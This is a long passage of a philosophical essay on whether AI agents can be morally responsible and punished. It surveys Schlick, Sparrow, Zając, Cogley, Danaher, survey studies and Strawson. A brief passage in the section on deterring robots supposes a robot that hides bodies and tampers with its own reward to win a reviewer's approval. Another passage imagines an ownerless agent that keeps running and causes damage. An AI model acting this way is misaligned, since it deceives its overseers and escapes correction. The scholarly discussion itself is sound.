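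Campbell, a Glasgow philosopher who believed in the freedom that Schlick dismissed, thought the theory easy to refute. He gives the example of a dog that steals the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well make it behave better next time, but nobody considers it morally responsible. Campbell explains that we think the dog couldn't help it, whereas we believe that people can sometimes break the chain of causes.

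Being open to influence by sanctions isn't enough to make someone morally responsible. A two-year-old who is scolded for pulling the cat's tail may stop doing it, but we don't hold her morally responsible. We will when she is twelve, because by then she understands that it hurts the cat and can stop herself. Few parents believe that she has also gained the power to interrupt the course of nature. She may even have been easier to influence at two. If responsibility grew with openness to influence, an obedient toddler would be more responsible than a swindler whom no punishment will ever reform.

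Schlick's theory faces a different difficulty over punishing the innocent. Suppose somebody is setting fire to barns, the police don't know who, and a convincing trial of an innocent man would frighten the culprit into stopping. The theory doesn't imply that the innocent man is responsible, because no motive of his led to the fires. But Schlick treats "Who is responsible?" and "Who is to be punished?" as one question, and here punishing someone who isn't responsible would serve the purpose of punishment. One could reply that this would not be punishment. *Justification of Punishment* allows that treatment can become so wayward that we should refuse to call it punishment. H. L. A. Hart called this kind of reply a "definitional stop", because it ends the discussion without giving a reason why the town may not treat the man this way.

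Punishment can't reform a poisoner who confesses on his deathbed, although it might still warn others. Campbell gives a clearer case, the dead, whom historians hold responsible for crimes committed centuries ago. The natural defence is that sanctions could in principle have influenced such people. Campbell thought Schlick could not say this without giving up his main idea, that responsibility matters to us as a means of controlling future conduct. Bonicalzi finds this criticism unpersuasive and compares the case with Schlick's theory of meaning, which requires only that a statement be verifiable in principle. The defence does keep the poisoner responsible, but because of what he was like when he acted rather than any good that punishing him would do.

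Campbell also describes a sincere but muddle-headed citizen who sacrifices a great deal to do what he believes is his duty, and endangers everyone else by doing it. We might penalise him to make him stop and still think him morally admirable. The same could be true of an agent that ordered the chairs because it honestly misread its instructions.

The theory also counts too many things as responsible. The thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints has an inner state that leads to wrong readings, and the complaints improve that state. If Schlick's defender replies that a real motive involves more, such as some grasp of what one is doing, then that grasp separates the agent from the thermometer, because both respond to correction.

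### Judging the practice, not the case

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas tried to preserve what was right in Schlick and Smart. He argues that the practice of praise and blame as a whole is worth having because, over time, it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. The rules of the practice determine whether to blame a particular person, and they depend on her capacities rather than on whether blaming her will do any good. She must have been able, in the circumstances, to recognise the relevant moral considerations and govern her conduct by them.

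A football referee similarly awards a penalty because there was a foul, not because a goal would liven up the match, although the rules exist to make good matches possible. The legal philosopher Alf Ross likewise holds, in *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment* (1975), that the conditions under which people count as guilty are adapted to the practical effects of condemning them.

Vargas's rules give more believable verdicts. The dog can't recognise that the chops belong to someone else in any sense that matters morally, and the toddler is only beginning to recognise such things. The innocent man didn't burn the barns. The poisoner had the capacities when he acted, so he remains responsible however little time he has left. Under these rules, an agent that could see why a wrong order matters, and check the quantity for that reason, might be responsible even if nobody had ever docked its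 wallet. Having a wallet would not make an agent responsible if it lacked that ability.

The standard objection is that it seems irrational to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Smart himself called such obedience "rule-worship" in a 1956 paper on utilitarianism. If trying the innocent man would save lives, someone who justifies blame by its effects seems to have no reason to refuse. Vargas's defenders can answer that people learn from blame because it follows what they have done. If the authorities could blame anyone whenever they found it convenient, people would learn to avoid attention rather than wrongdoing. This is a good answer for a practice that people can observe, but it doesn't cover a frame-up that stays secret forever.

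Machines raise a further problem for this theory. Vargas justifies blame by its power to cultivate moral agency, and no quicker method exists for human beings. Developers, however, can retrain an AI system or change its instructions without blaming it. An AI agent might therefore have every capacity listed in the rules, yet the reason for having those rules might barely apply to it. Schlick treats openness to sanctions as part of responsibility itself, whereas Vargas holds that sanctions help to produce responsible people. It is an open question whether they would also help to produce responsible machines.

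### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders compared artificial agents with dogs. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They require no feelings, intentions or understanding, and call the result "mind-less morality". In their view, such an agent can be accountable as the source of harm, but it isn't responsible, and praise and blame are inappropriate.

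In place of punishment, they suggest three kinds of censure: monitoring and modifying the agent, disconnecting it from the rest of cyberspace, or deleting it. The company with 400 chairs could retrain its agent, cut off its access to suppliers, or erase it. These measures don't have to be unpleasant for the agent, and they don't work by frightening it.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson reply that these measures are ordinary cybersecurity takedowns. They see little value in saying that someone who swats a fly attributes responsibility to it, or in calling the fly a moral agent. They add that an AI agent need not have a concept of deletion, let alone fear it, unless somebody builds that in.

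They are right that censure of this sort has little to do with responsibility in the usual sense, but the proposal is still useful for finding faults. If investigators discover that the 400 chairs came from a habit the agent had learned, and not from an employee's typing error, they know what to repair, even if nobody deserves blame. As Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge, the proposal also leaves people with the means to steer the artificial agent and the responsibility for doing so.

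### Responsibility by decision

Floridi and Sanders still decide what an agent is by looking at its features. Joel Leibo and colleagues reject that approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They hold that nobody can discover whether an AI system is a person, because a community makes something a person by treating it as one. They define a person as something with an address and a bundle of obligations, both those it owes others and those others owe it. The address is a stable way to identify the person, communicate with it and make it face consequences, as a company has a registration and a head office.

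The rights and obligations in the bundle can be assigned separately. Leibo and colleagues take this idea from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed, for example, that a right to use land needn't include a right to sell it. Similarly, a society could make an AI agent open to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without first settling whether it is conscious.

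Two of their examples show how much the contents of the bundle can vary. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has done, which is useful when the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The ship's bundle consists mostly of liabilities. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and most of the river's bundle is what people owe to it. Neither arrangement assumes that the ship or the river is conscious.

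They most want to solve the case of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and then does serious damage. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian would not be enough, because owners die, hide, or claim they could not have foreseen what the agent did. If the agent were a person for this purpose, a court could proceed against it directly and seize its funds or halt its software, regardless of what escrow or insurance arrangements backed it.

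Leibo and colleagues' account makes it hard to accept all this as law but deny that it makes the agent *morally* responsible. They argue that people call a norm moral to claim that it is especially important and applies very widely. On their view, unwritten rules create moral persons just as written rules create legal ones.

This makes it hard to explain how a whole community could be wrong. The ancient travel writer Pausanias tells of a statue on the island of Thasos that fell on a man and killed him. His sons prosecuted it for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. A pragmatist can object that the trial was useless because it would not stop other statues from falling. But if it had comforted the sons and prevented a feud, it would have been useful even though the statue had done nothing wrong. The barn fires raised the same difficulty for Schlick, because what it is useful to say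 about responsibility can differ from what is true.

### Reasons to blame a car

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, avoid this difficulty by asking whether it makes sense to blame AI systems and mostly leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They argue that blame does several useful things for us, and that if it would still do enough of them when aimed at an AI system, we have some reason to blame the system, though other reasons may outweigh it. They restrict this argument to systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them.

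They don't rely on retribution, partly because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself and partly because they don't see how blame would harm a machine. They are more hopeful that blame could change a machine's behaviour. An AI system could learn from complaints directly or pass them to a human supervisor who reprograms it. It might even learn better than a person, since it need not be weak-willed or start blaming its accuser.

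But their most distinctive argument is that some uses of blame require nothing of its target. If a self-driving car puts a quick journey ahead of the safety of pedestrians, they can blame it to protest that their safety matters, to show one another which rules they stand by, and to start a discussion about how cars ought to behave. The car doesn't have to understand any of this. Similarly, people condemn American slaveholders who died long ago, and doing so still helps the living work out what they think. Blame can also adjust a relationship. An employer who finds that his butler has become careless with the staff rota gives the job to someone else, and a household could withdraw its trust from an AI system in the same way.

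Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming something that isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because it hurts, so this worry doesn't apply if blame can't hurt the machine. Accounts that base blame on the attitudes behind an act would raise other worries.

The argument gives people reasons to blame the car, but we learn very little about the car from those reasons. We can usefully condemn the slaveholders now because they were responsible then, whereas it is in doubt whether the car has ever been responsible for anything. The pedestrians could also make the same protest by blaming the manufacturer, which can recall the cars. Altehenger and Menges concede that blaming an AI system may let its designers off too easily. They reply that sometimes no one else is to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit is out of reach while a victim needs immediate support. Their reply seems right, but it supports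 an angry remark at the roadside better than it supports a general practice of blaming cars.

### Why the same purpose might exclude machines

Schmitz and Bryson share the starting point of these proposals, that accountability exists for the good of society. They reach the opposite conclusion, that only humans should be held to account as moral agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accountability maintains and improves society by encouraging good conduct and discouraging bad.
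2. It can do this only if those held to account respond reliably to penalties.
3. Adult humans do, because their aversion to losing their liberty, their status or their health is permanent and built in.
4. AI systems don't, because a developer, an operator or an intruder can alter or delete their response to penalties at any time.
5. So society should hold humans to account, and not AI systems.

Many animals also have lasting aversions, but Schmitz and Bryson exclude them because people can't negotiate with them about rules. They fear that if officials treat an AI system as a moral agent, it will become an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears unnoticed. A clerk who refuses someone's benefits could say the system decided, and the applicant would have nobody to argue with. Altehenger and Menges treat this danger as something to weigh in each case. Schmitz and Bryson, who are writing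 about governments, think it threatens the legitimacy of the whole institution.

Leibo and colleagues could accept that an AI system's response to penalties is easy to remove. They need not accept that accountability works only if the party held to account responds reliably, and this is where the two sides disagree. An arrested ship does not respond at all, but its sale pays the claim, and the prospect of losing it brings the owners to court.

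Which side is right depends on the sanction's purpose. To compensate victims or stop the damage, a court only needs access to the agent's money and software. But a sanction can deter the agent only if the agent has a lasting aversion to it. Arresting a ship deters its owners, so the ship example doesn't show that deterrence can work without such an aversion. Seizing an ownerless AI agent's funds might compensate the victims without deterring anyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also suggests that the threat of losing property could deter AI agents. Schmitz and Bryson's objection to this is strong, because an agent that guards its money today may be indifferent to it after an update.

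Human responses to penalties can also fail, through drink, illness or despair, but nobody can remove them from a healthy adult by editing a file, as engineers can with current AI systems. Engineers might one day build a system whose aversions no one could alter, however, so this difference doesn't justify Schmitz and Bryson's claim that digital systems can *never* rationally be treated as moral agents. They separately argue against putting an unalterable system into a government office. Human officials can keep one another in check because they have roughly equal powers and differing moral outlooks, but many copies of one system could not. This is a good reason not to employ such a system, but it doesn't settle what a court should do with one that is already running without an owner.

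## Whether a responsible agent must be able to be punished

Schmitz and Bryson would refuse to hold machines to account because a penalty may not affect them. An older argument goes further by making the capacity to suffer punishment a necessary condition of responsibility, however clever the machine is.

### Sparrow's killer robot

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, makes the argument. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

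Sparrow thinks that the least we owe an enemy is that somebody accepts responsibility for killing him. But the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the commander didn't choose this target. That leaves the machine. Sparrow's case against holding it responsible runs roughly as follows:

1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
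2. Nothing is a fitting target of punishment unless we can at least conceive of punishing it.
3. Nothing we do to someone is punishment unless he suffers from it.
4. The suffering must be of a kind that makes moral claims on us.
5. We can't conceive of the machines now in prospect suffering in that way.
6. So those machines are not morally responsible for what they do.

Sparrow considers several ways of punishing the aircraft. If it earned wages to spend on its own projects, the army could dock its wages for minor offences, much as the owner in the blog post debits his agent's wallet. For serious crimes the army could lock the aircraft up, send electric shocks to the electrodes with which it senses damage, or destroy it. Sparrow allows that these measures might satisfy our desire for revenge, but he doubts that they would be punishment, because he finds it hard to imagine the machine suffering.

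The fourth premise sets a high standard, since we would have to be able to pity the aircraft. If a victim's relative asked whether it had suffered enough, it would not be enough to reply that its gears need oil or that it misses playing chess online. If another aircraft turned out to have dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged this one and owed it compensation.

Engineers might one day build a machine that met this standard, though Sparrow doubts it. He argues that the machine would then be one of our soldiers, and its destruction ought to trouble us as much as a soldier's death. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers, so a punishable robot would defeat the purpose of building it. The assumption that a suffering machine would deserve concern is common. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a systematic review that found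 the capacity for feeling among the criteria writers most often invoke for giving an AI moral consideration. But this dilemma is about whether to build punishable robots, and it gives no reason to doubt that such a robot would be responsible.

Sparrow also compares robots with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the officers who send them into battle don't fully control what they do. Yet the children aren't fitting targets of punishment, because they don't understand the full moral significance of killing and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. Sparrow expects robots to be similarly too independent for anyone else to be held responsible for their actions, but not developed enough to be held responsible themselves.

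The comparison doesn't help Sparrow's third and fourth premises. A ten-year-old with a rifle can suffer as much as anyone, and we have very strong moral reasons to care about her suffering. We excuse her because of what she doesn't understand. The aircraft may know what its bomb will do and still, like the child, have little idea why that matters. If so, the same lack of understanding would excuse it, and we could reach Sparrow's conclusion without appealing to suffering.

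### The dead and the indifferent

The dead, whom Campbell cited against Schlick, are an easier case for Sparrow. Nobody can punish a murderer who dies before the police come for him, but Sparrow requires only that punishing him would be appropriate and that we can imagine doing it. Zac Cogley draws a similar distinction in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. Stephen Kershnar had pointed out that a dying woman may use force to defend others even though nobody will be able to hold her to account for her mistakes. Cogley replies that what matters is whether someone deserves blame, which doesn't depend on whether they are still there to receive it.

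A murderer who is indifferent to every penalty is a bigger problem for the view that a responsible agent must be able to be punished. He knew what he was doing and understands why it was wrong. But he is as content in prison as at home, has no use for money, would miss nobody, and does not care whether he lives. Years of ascetic training have even taught him not to mind pain. Hardly anyone would conclude that he is not responsible for the murder.

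Sparrow could reply that we can imagine the man minding. But we can also imagine the aircraft minding, as science fiction writers often do, so on this reading the second premise no longer excludes machines. If Sparrow instead requires that the offender, as he actually is, be able to suffer from punishment, the premise excludes both the aircraft and the murderer from responsibility. Sparrow might distinguish the two cases by saying that human beings typically suffer in prison, but it would be strange if this man were responsible for a murder only because other people dislike being locked up.

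Both cases raise the question of whether responsibility explains fitness for punishment or the other way round. We normally say that the murderer deserves punishment because he killed someone knowingly and without excuse, not that he is responsible because he deserves punishment. This alone doesn't refute Sparrow. If every responsible agent is fit for punishment, then anything unfit for punishment isn't responsible, whichever explains the other. His argument fails only if someone can deserve a punishment that he is unable to undergo.

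A borrower who has lost everything still owes the bank the full amount, although he can't pay any of it. The indifferent murderer seems to be in the same position, since he deserves to suffer for what he did but can't. Sparrow would have to explain why desert differs from debt.

The step from blame to punishment in the first premise is also doubtful. A friend who forgets to feed your cat is to blame, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to punish her. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, note that most ethicists don't think the main considerations about retributive punishment automatically carry over to blame. So a machine might be a fitting target of blame but not of punishment.

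### Whether punishment has to hurt

Sparrow gives little argument for his third premise. He assumes that the most plausible accounts of punishment require suffering, but adds in a note that this depends on what punishment is for. Retribution and deterrence seem to require suffering, while education and reform may not.

Not all definitions of punishment require the intentional infliction of suffering. *What's in a name?* reads Hart's five elements as describing this, but also mentions Herman Bianchi, who wrote of punishment as an unwillingness to give in to crime. That definition seems too broad, since it would count fitting a burglar alarm as punishment.

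Other definitions are based on deprivation. In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls described punishment as the legal loss of some of a citizen's normal rights for breaking the law. On this definition, a court punishes a millionaire when it fines him, even if his accountant pays and he never notices. The aircraft has no rights to lose now. If the law gave it a right to own property, a court could punish it by taking that property, whether or not it felt anything.

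On Feinberg's account, punishment also expresses condemnation. A military court could formally condemn the aircraft for killing prisoners and order its destruction, even though the aircraft feels nothing. Even if condemnation requires a listener who understands it, the aircraft would only have to understand what the court was saying about the dead prisoners, and a listener can understand that without being hurt by it.

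The more narrowly a defender of Sparrow defines punishment, for instance by excluding painless measures, the harder it becomes to see why every responsible agent must be able to be punished. If punishment includes any formal condemnation or loss of rights, then plausibly responsible agents must be liable to it, but machines might be too. A definition that includes only what hurts may exclude machines, but it also excludes the indifferent murderer, who is still responsible for his crime.

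The fourth premise conflates two ideas. The first, that real suffering always makes some moral claim on others, seems true. The second is that machines must be able to express their suffering in a way that convinces us. But a man whose face is completely paralysed suffers no less and is no less responsible for his acts, though others may find it hard to tell what he feels. Expression affects whether we can recognise a responsible machine, but a machine could be responsible without our recognising it.

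### Deterring a robot that feels nothing

Maciej Zając accepts that robots without feelings can't suffer retribution, but argues in *Punishing Robots* that punishment's three other purposes don't require suffering. To incapacitate a robot, an army can switch it off or destroy it. To reform it, engineers can reprogram or retrain it. Deterrence is less obvious, because people are deterred by the prospect of something unpleasant. Zając replies that a threat to frustrate an agent's goals can deter it even if it wouldn't feel the frustration.

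He imagines a robot that wants a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders are to clear a house of armed opponents, and they state that if any unarmed person dies, the mission will be declared a failure with a probability of 90%. Suppose the robot has a chance p of clearing the house without killing an unarmed person, and a chance q if it kills one. After a killing, only one cleared house in ten will count as a success, so the robot does better by killing only if

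0.1 × q > p

If killing would make the robot certain to clear the house, q is 1, and the robot kills only if its chance of clearing the house without killing is below 10%. If that chance were 50%, killing would mean giving up a 50% chance for the equivalent of a 10% chance. If killing would give it only an 80% chance of clearing the house, the threshold falls to 8%. The less likely the robot is to succeed by killing, the lower its chance without killing must be before it kills.

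This is deterrence in the full sense, since the robot weighs an expected loss against an expected gain and often refrains. Zając distinguishes deterrence from prevention, which can take the form of orders under which the mission fails if any unarmed person dies. A robot whose only goal is to fulfil such orders can never succeed by killing an unarmed person.

The order has a serious flaw, however, because the penalty applies only once, no matter how many people die. After the first death, the robot's orders give it no reason to spare anyone else. A legislator who prescribed the same sentence for one murder as for ten would face the same problem. The army could fix this by making each further death cut the remaining chance of success by another 90%, which would leave 1% after two deaths and 0.1% after three.

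Zając notices a related flaw in an order that allows up to three deaths. Suppose a house has four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot has cleared three rooms without killing a civilian. The order now allows it to throw grenades into the last room, because killing all three civilians there would not exceed the limit. Zając proposes that human supervisors reset the orders as events unfold. But Sparrow expects armies to give up close supervision, because modern combat is too fast for it and an enemy can cut the communication links. Supervisors would then be least able to reset the orders in the cases where Sparrow's problem is worst.

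The robot would also have reason to hide the bodies, since it wants a good verdict from the reviewer, not a clean mission. Zając mentions that a robot might tamper with its own reward, but he doesn't think this is a serious danger for machines at the level of sophistication he has in mind. This seems optimistic, because a robot that can weigh a 10% chance against an 8% chance can probably also work out what the reviewer won't see.

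Even if the threats worked perfectly, they wouldn't make the robot responsible, and Zając doesn't say that they would. He thinks armies could do without responsible robots, because the laws of war exist to limit harm, and retribution matters little compared with saving lives. He notes that states often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. This is a good reply to Sparrow's demand for punishment, but Sparrow also thought that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and what the reasons were, which they can't learn from a well-designed incentive.

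### Machine guilt

Cogley makes the bolder claim that robots without feelings could themselves be responsible and that we would have reasons to punish them. He argues that a robot working among people will sometimes make moral mistakes and must be able to learn from criticism. He therefore proposes "machine guilt", a state in which a robot represents that it has acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was. These representations cause it to revise its view of which acts are acceptable, even if it doesn't feel bad.

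Cogley holds that someone deserves blame when the purposes of blame apply to him. One purpose is to mark an act as wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Both would apply to a robot that can do wrong, register the criticism and tell its critics that it is changing its ways. The robot would be responsible only within its own field, such as combat, just as a program that plays expert Go may be useless at chess.

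Cogley concedes that something that does not harm its target is not strictly punishment, so he uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that condemns what it did. The usual reasons for punishing people would apply, since punishment* could deter others, restore trust, express condemnation and teach that such acts are wrong. In people, some of these benefits depend on the pain of guilt. Cogley thinks it is better if a robot can improve without that pain. If we object because we want the wrongdoer to hurt, he thinks we are wrong to want that.

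Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Destroying a robot doesn't teach it anything, and other robots will learn from its destruction only if engineers have designed them to. An instruction might teach those robots just as well. Cogley himself asks why engineers shouldn't build a robot that feels machine guilt as soon as somebody tells it it has done wrong. He answers that this depends on how closely we want to imitate human practice. Punishment is then optional, and the robot's responsibility comes from its ability to respond to moral criticism.

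Machine guilt may not give it that ability. Cogley suggests training robots on recordings of real battles, with people scoring possible actions as more or less morally correct. A robot trained this way might represent that an act was wrong, or only that the scorers would give it a low score. Scorers can be mistaken, as the raters were about the Great Wall, and a robot with machine guilt in the full sense would need a way to disagree with them.

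### The retribution gap

Zając and Cogley both give little weight to the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks this wish will cause trouble whether or not it is justified. People who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots do more of our work, they will cause more harm, but they will lack the mental capacities that make someone deserving of punishment, and their makers often won't have foreseen what they did. People will then want retribution but have nobody to direct it at. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and thinks it is harder to close than a gap in compensation, which insurance or liability without fault might close.

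He supports his account of human nature with evidence that people readily see events as the work of agents, will pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and tend to set punishments by what the offender deserves. Kneer and Christen object that the psychological evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, and that many studies suggest punishment serves social purposes.

Danaher admits that a strict retributivist would see no gap. Retributivists want the guilty to be punished, and if nobody is guilty, nobody is escaping deserved punishment. The gap exists because people want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, so it doesn't support the idea that the robot is responsible.

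Having no one to punish for harm caused by a robot could still have bad effects. The public might turn on an innocent programmer, or lose respect for courts that never seem to punish anyone. People might also become more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. One response, drawn from military law, is to hold those in charge responsible for what their robots do. Danaher warns that this can also create scapegoats. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

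Another way would be to let people punish the robot. In the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher accepts that people may react similarly to robots and feel better for it, particularly if the robots look human. But he thinks we would be tricking ourselves, and that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

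Critics question different parts of this picture. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that our retributive intuitions are open to debunking, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining its origin. According to Lima and colleagues, such critics hold that people can learn to control these intuitions. Sven Nyholm denies that automated cars act independently of human beings. *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) replies that even if he is right, it often remains unclear how to divide responsibility among the people involved. *Retribution gaps beyond AI* argues that floods and storms that human activity helped cause through climate change can also leave people with nobody to punish. On that view, the gap does not come from machine autonomy.

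### People who want to punish machines

The most direct evidence on what the public wants comes from Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They surveyed 3,315 US residents online and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by a person, a robot or a disembodied AI program, then rated how responsible the agent was and how much it should be punished on a four-point scale, which appears to run from 0 to 3. On average, participants gave the machines 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment, and the humans 2.34 and 2.41. They rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54.

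Those who had a machine to judge also answered questions on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint of zero:

| Question about punishing machines | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would it achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would it deter the machine from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Would it reform the machine? | +0.55 |
| Should machines be allowed to own assets? | −0.96 |
| Should they have physical independence? | −0.55 |

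Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they believe that punishment would neither deter machines nor achieve retribution, and even though they refuse to give machines anything that a court could take away. Participants did think punishment could reform a machine, but those with more faith in reform were no keener to punish (the correlation was −0.02), which suggests that they didn't just want somebody to fix the machine. Those who expected punishment to deter were somewhat keener (0.34), as were those who expected it to achieve retribution (0.28).

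Participants who most wanted to punish the machine were also less likely to think punishment pointless, so part of the conflict may lie between participants rather than within each one. This can't explain all of the conflict, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the wish to punish. The order of the questions may also have made punishment seem a normal option, because participants considered what punishing a machine would achieve before they read about the harm.

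Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. About half the readers were told that the pilot was human, and the rest that it was an AI system. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but their average rating of its moral responsibility was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, except in Japan, where it didn't differ significantly from the midpoint. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together was almost the same in both versions, as if readers were dividing a fixed amount of blame between them.

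Sparrow had written that we typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. These readers didn't, although the study asked about responsibility, not punishment. In another experiment, which Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven hidden objects. Robovie insisted that they had found only five, however many they had actually found. Afterwards, 65% of participants held the robot at least somewhat accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. Researchers were secretly operating Robovie, so these participants held it accountable for decisions it hadn't made.

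People can want to punish an AI that is neither culpable nor able to experience punishment, as Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) make clear in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. They review an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided a sum of money unfairly. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response leaves victims of AI unsatisfied, whether it punishes the machine or a developer in its place. Courts can therefore use studies of this kind to learn what the public will accept, but not to determine whether the machine is responsible.

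### Pigs, carts and locomotives

Punishing something does not make it responsible, as many historical cases show. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. It did not condemn her six piglets, which had blood on them, because nobody had proved that they took part. Cogley mentions other medieval courts that found locusts guilty of destroying crops and condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg.

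The sow had nearly everything that Sparrow finds missing in the aircraft. She could suffer, her suffering ought to have troubled the people who hanged her, and if another pig had killed the boy, they would have hanged her for something she hadn't done. The court also examined the evidence with some care. But the trial didn't make her any more responsible for the boy's death, because she couldn't understand what she had done or connect the hanging with it. Sparrow's child soldiers also have limited understanding, but hers was more limited still.

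It is hard to know what the judges believed. If they thought the sow understood her crime, they were mistaken, and hanging her did not make their belief true. But they may not have thought this. Ungless and colleagues cite Watson's suggestion that animal trials were a legal fiction judges used when they had no satisfactory remedy. The trial could then have served the boy's family, like the trial of the statue on Thasos, without anyone believing that pigs commit murder.

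English law went further and applied a similar practice to objects. Until Parliament abolished it in 1846, a cart or a horse that had caused someone's death was forfeit to the Crown as a "deodand", from the Latin for "to be given to God". A jury usually put a value on the thing, and the owner paid that sum. Nobody had to show that the owner had done anything wrong. When juries began to set high values on locomotives after fatal accidents, they gave the railway companies a new reason to run their trains safely but did not change the locomotives themselves.

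## What makes blame fair

When we blame people, we have to ask whether the blame is fair to them, a question that a jury putting a price on a locomotive did not have to consider. Fairness depends mainly on what was true of the person before anyone thought of a sanction. Many philosophers conclude that sanctions presuppose responsibility and cannot create it. They disagree about whether the person must already have an attitude towards other people, an ability to respond to reasons, or feelings.

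### The will behind an act

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) argues that theories such as Schlick's, which justify blame by its useful influence, overlook the vital point that much blame begins as a reaction. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Resentment is a reaction to someone's ill will or indifference towards you, as gratitude is a reaction to goodwill. Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes, and he thinks they reflect a demand we all make for some degree of goodwill from one another.

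Strawson sorts the grounds for giving up resentment into two groups. "He was pushed" and "He didn't know" excuse an act. They show that the injury was compatible with goodwill, and we go on treating the man as responsible. "He's only a child" and "He's deranged" exempt the person himself. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards him, seeing him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We can fight, fear, pity or even love him, but we can't resent him, forgive him or quarrel with him. The Open University's study guide to the essay explains that the same two groups of pleas apply to the impersonal versions of attitudes like resentment, such as indignation on someone else's behalf.

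Training is therefore one of the things we do to people when we have stopped blaming them. An owner who debits his AI agent's wallet to improve its behaviour is taking the objective attitude, even if he sounds angry. So successful training is no sign that the agent is responsible. Nor does the owner's attitude prove that the agent is exempt from responsibility, because we can take the same attitude to normal adults for a while, as an aid to policy or to escape the strain of dealing with them.

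McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, though one who also appeals to natural human attitudes and everyday practice. If she is right, Strawson's disagreement with Schlick is narrower than it looks. The benefits of resentment may help justify our having it at all, much as Vargas justifies blame. But when we resent a particular person, our resentment is still about what his act showed, not about how to improve him.

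### Three kinds of responsibility

Suppose a landlord turns off the heating in January to drive out an elderly tenant. His neighbours may think him callous. They may ask him why he thought a higher rent was worth her health. The tenant may be furious, and a court may fine him. These reactions correspond to three kinds of responsibility, which theorists now usually call attributability (the neighbours' judgment of him), answerability (their demand for his reasons) and accountability (the tenant's anger and the fine).

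Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it. David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, in "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011). Someone is answerable for an act if she can give the reasons she took to justify it.

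The three don't always occur together. A mother may go on loving a son who has robbed her, and her love expresses who she is even though she can't justify it. A six-year-old who hides her brother's shoes can show some spite and explain exactly why she did it, but still be too young for more than a very mild sanction.

Fairness matters most for accountability. Brink and Nelkin (2024), following Watson, give the example of a small child whom it might be unfair to blame for not breaking up a fight. A low opinion of someone may be mistaken, but a sanction also burdens her, so she can complain that she had no fair chance to avoid it. H. L. A. Hart defended legal excuses on similar grounds. If the law punishes only people who could have obeyed it, each person can find out the penalty for a crime in advance and decide whether to risk it.

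### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out in detail what a person must be able to do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that someone is responsible for an act only if the process that led to it was her own and was responsive to reasons. Responsiveness has two parts:

- Receptivity: she would recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons.
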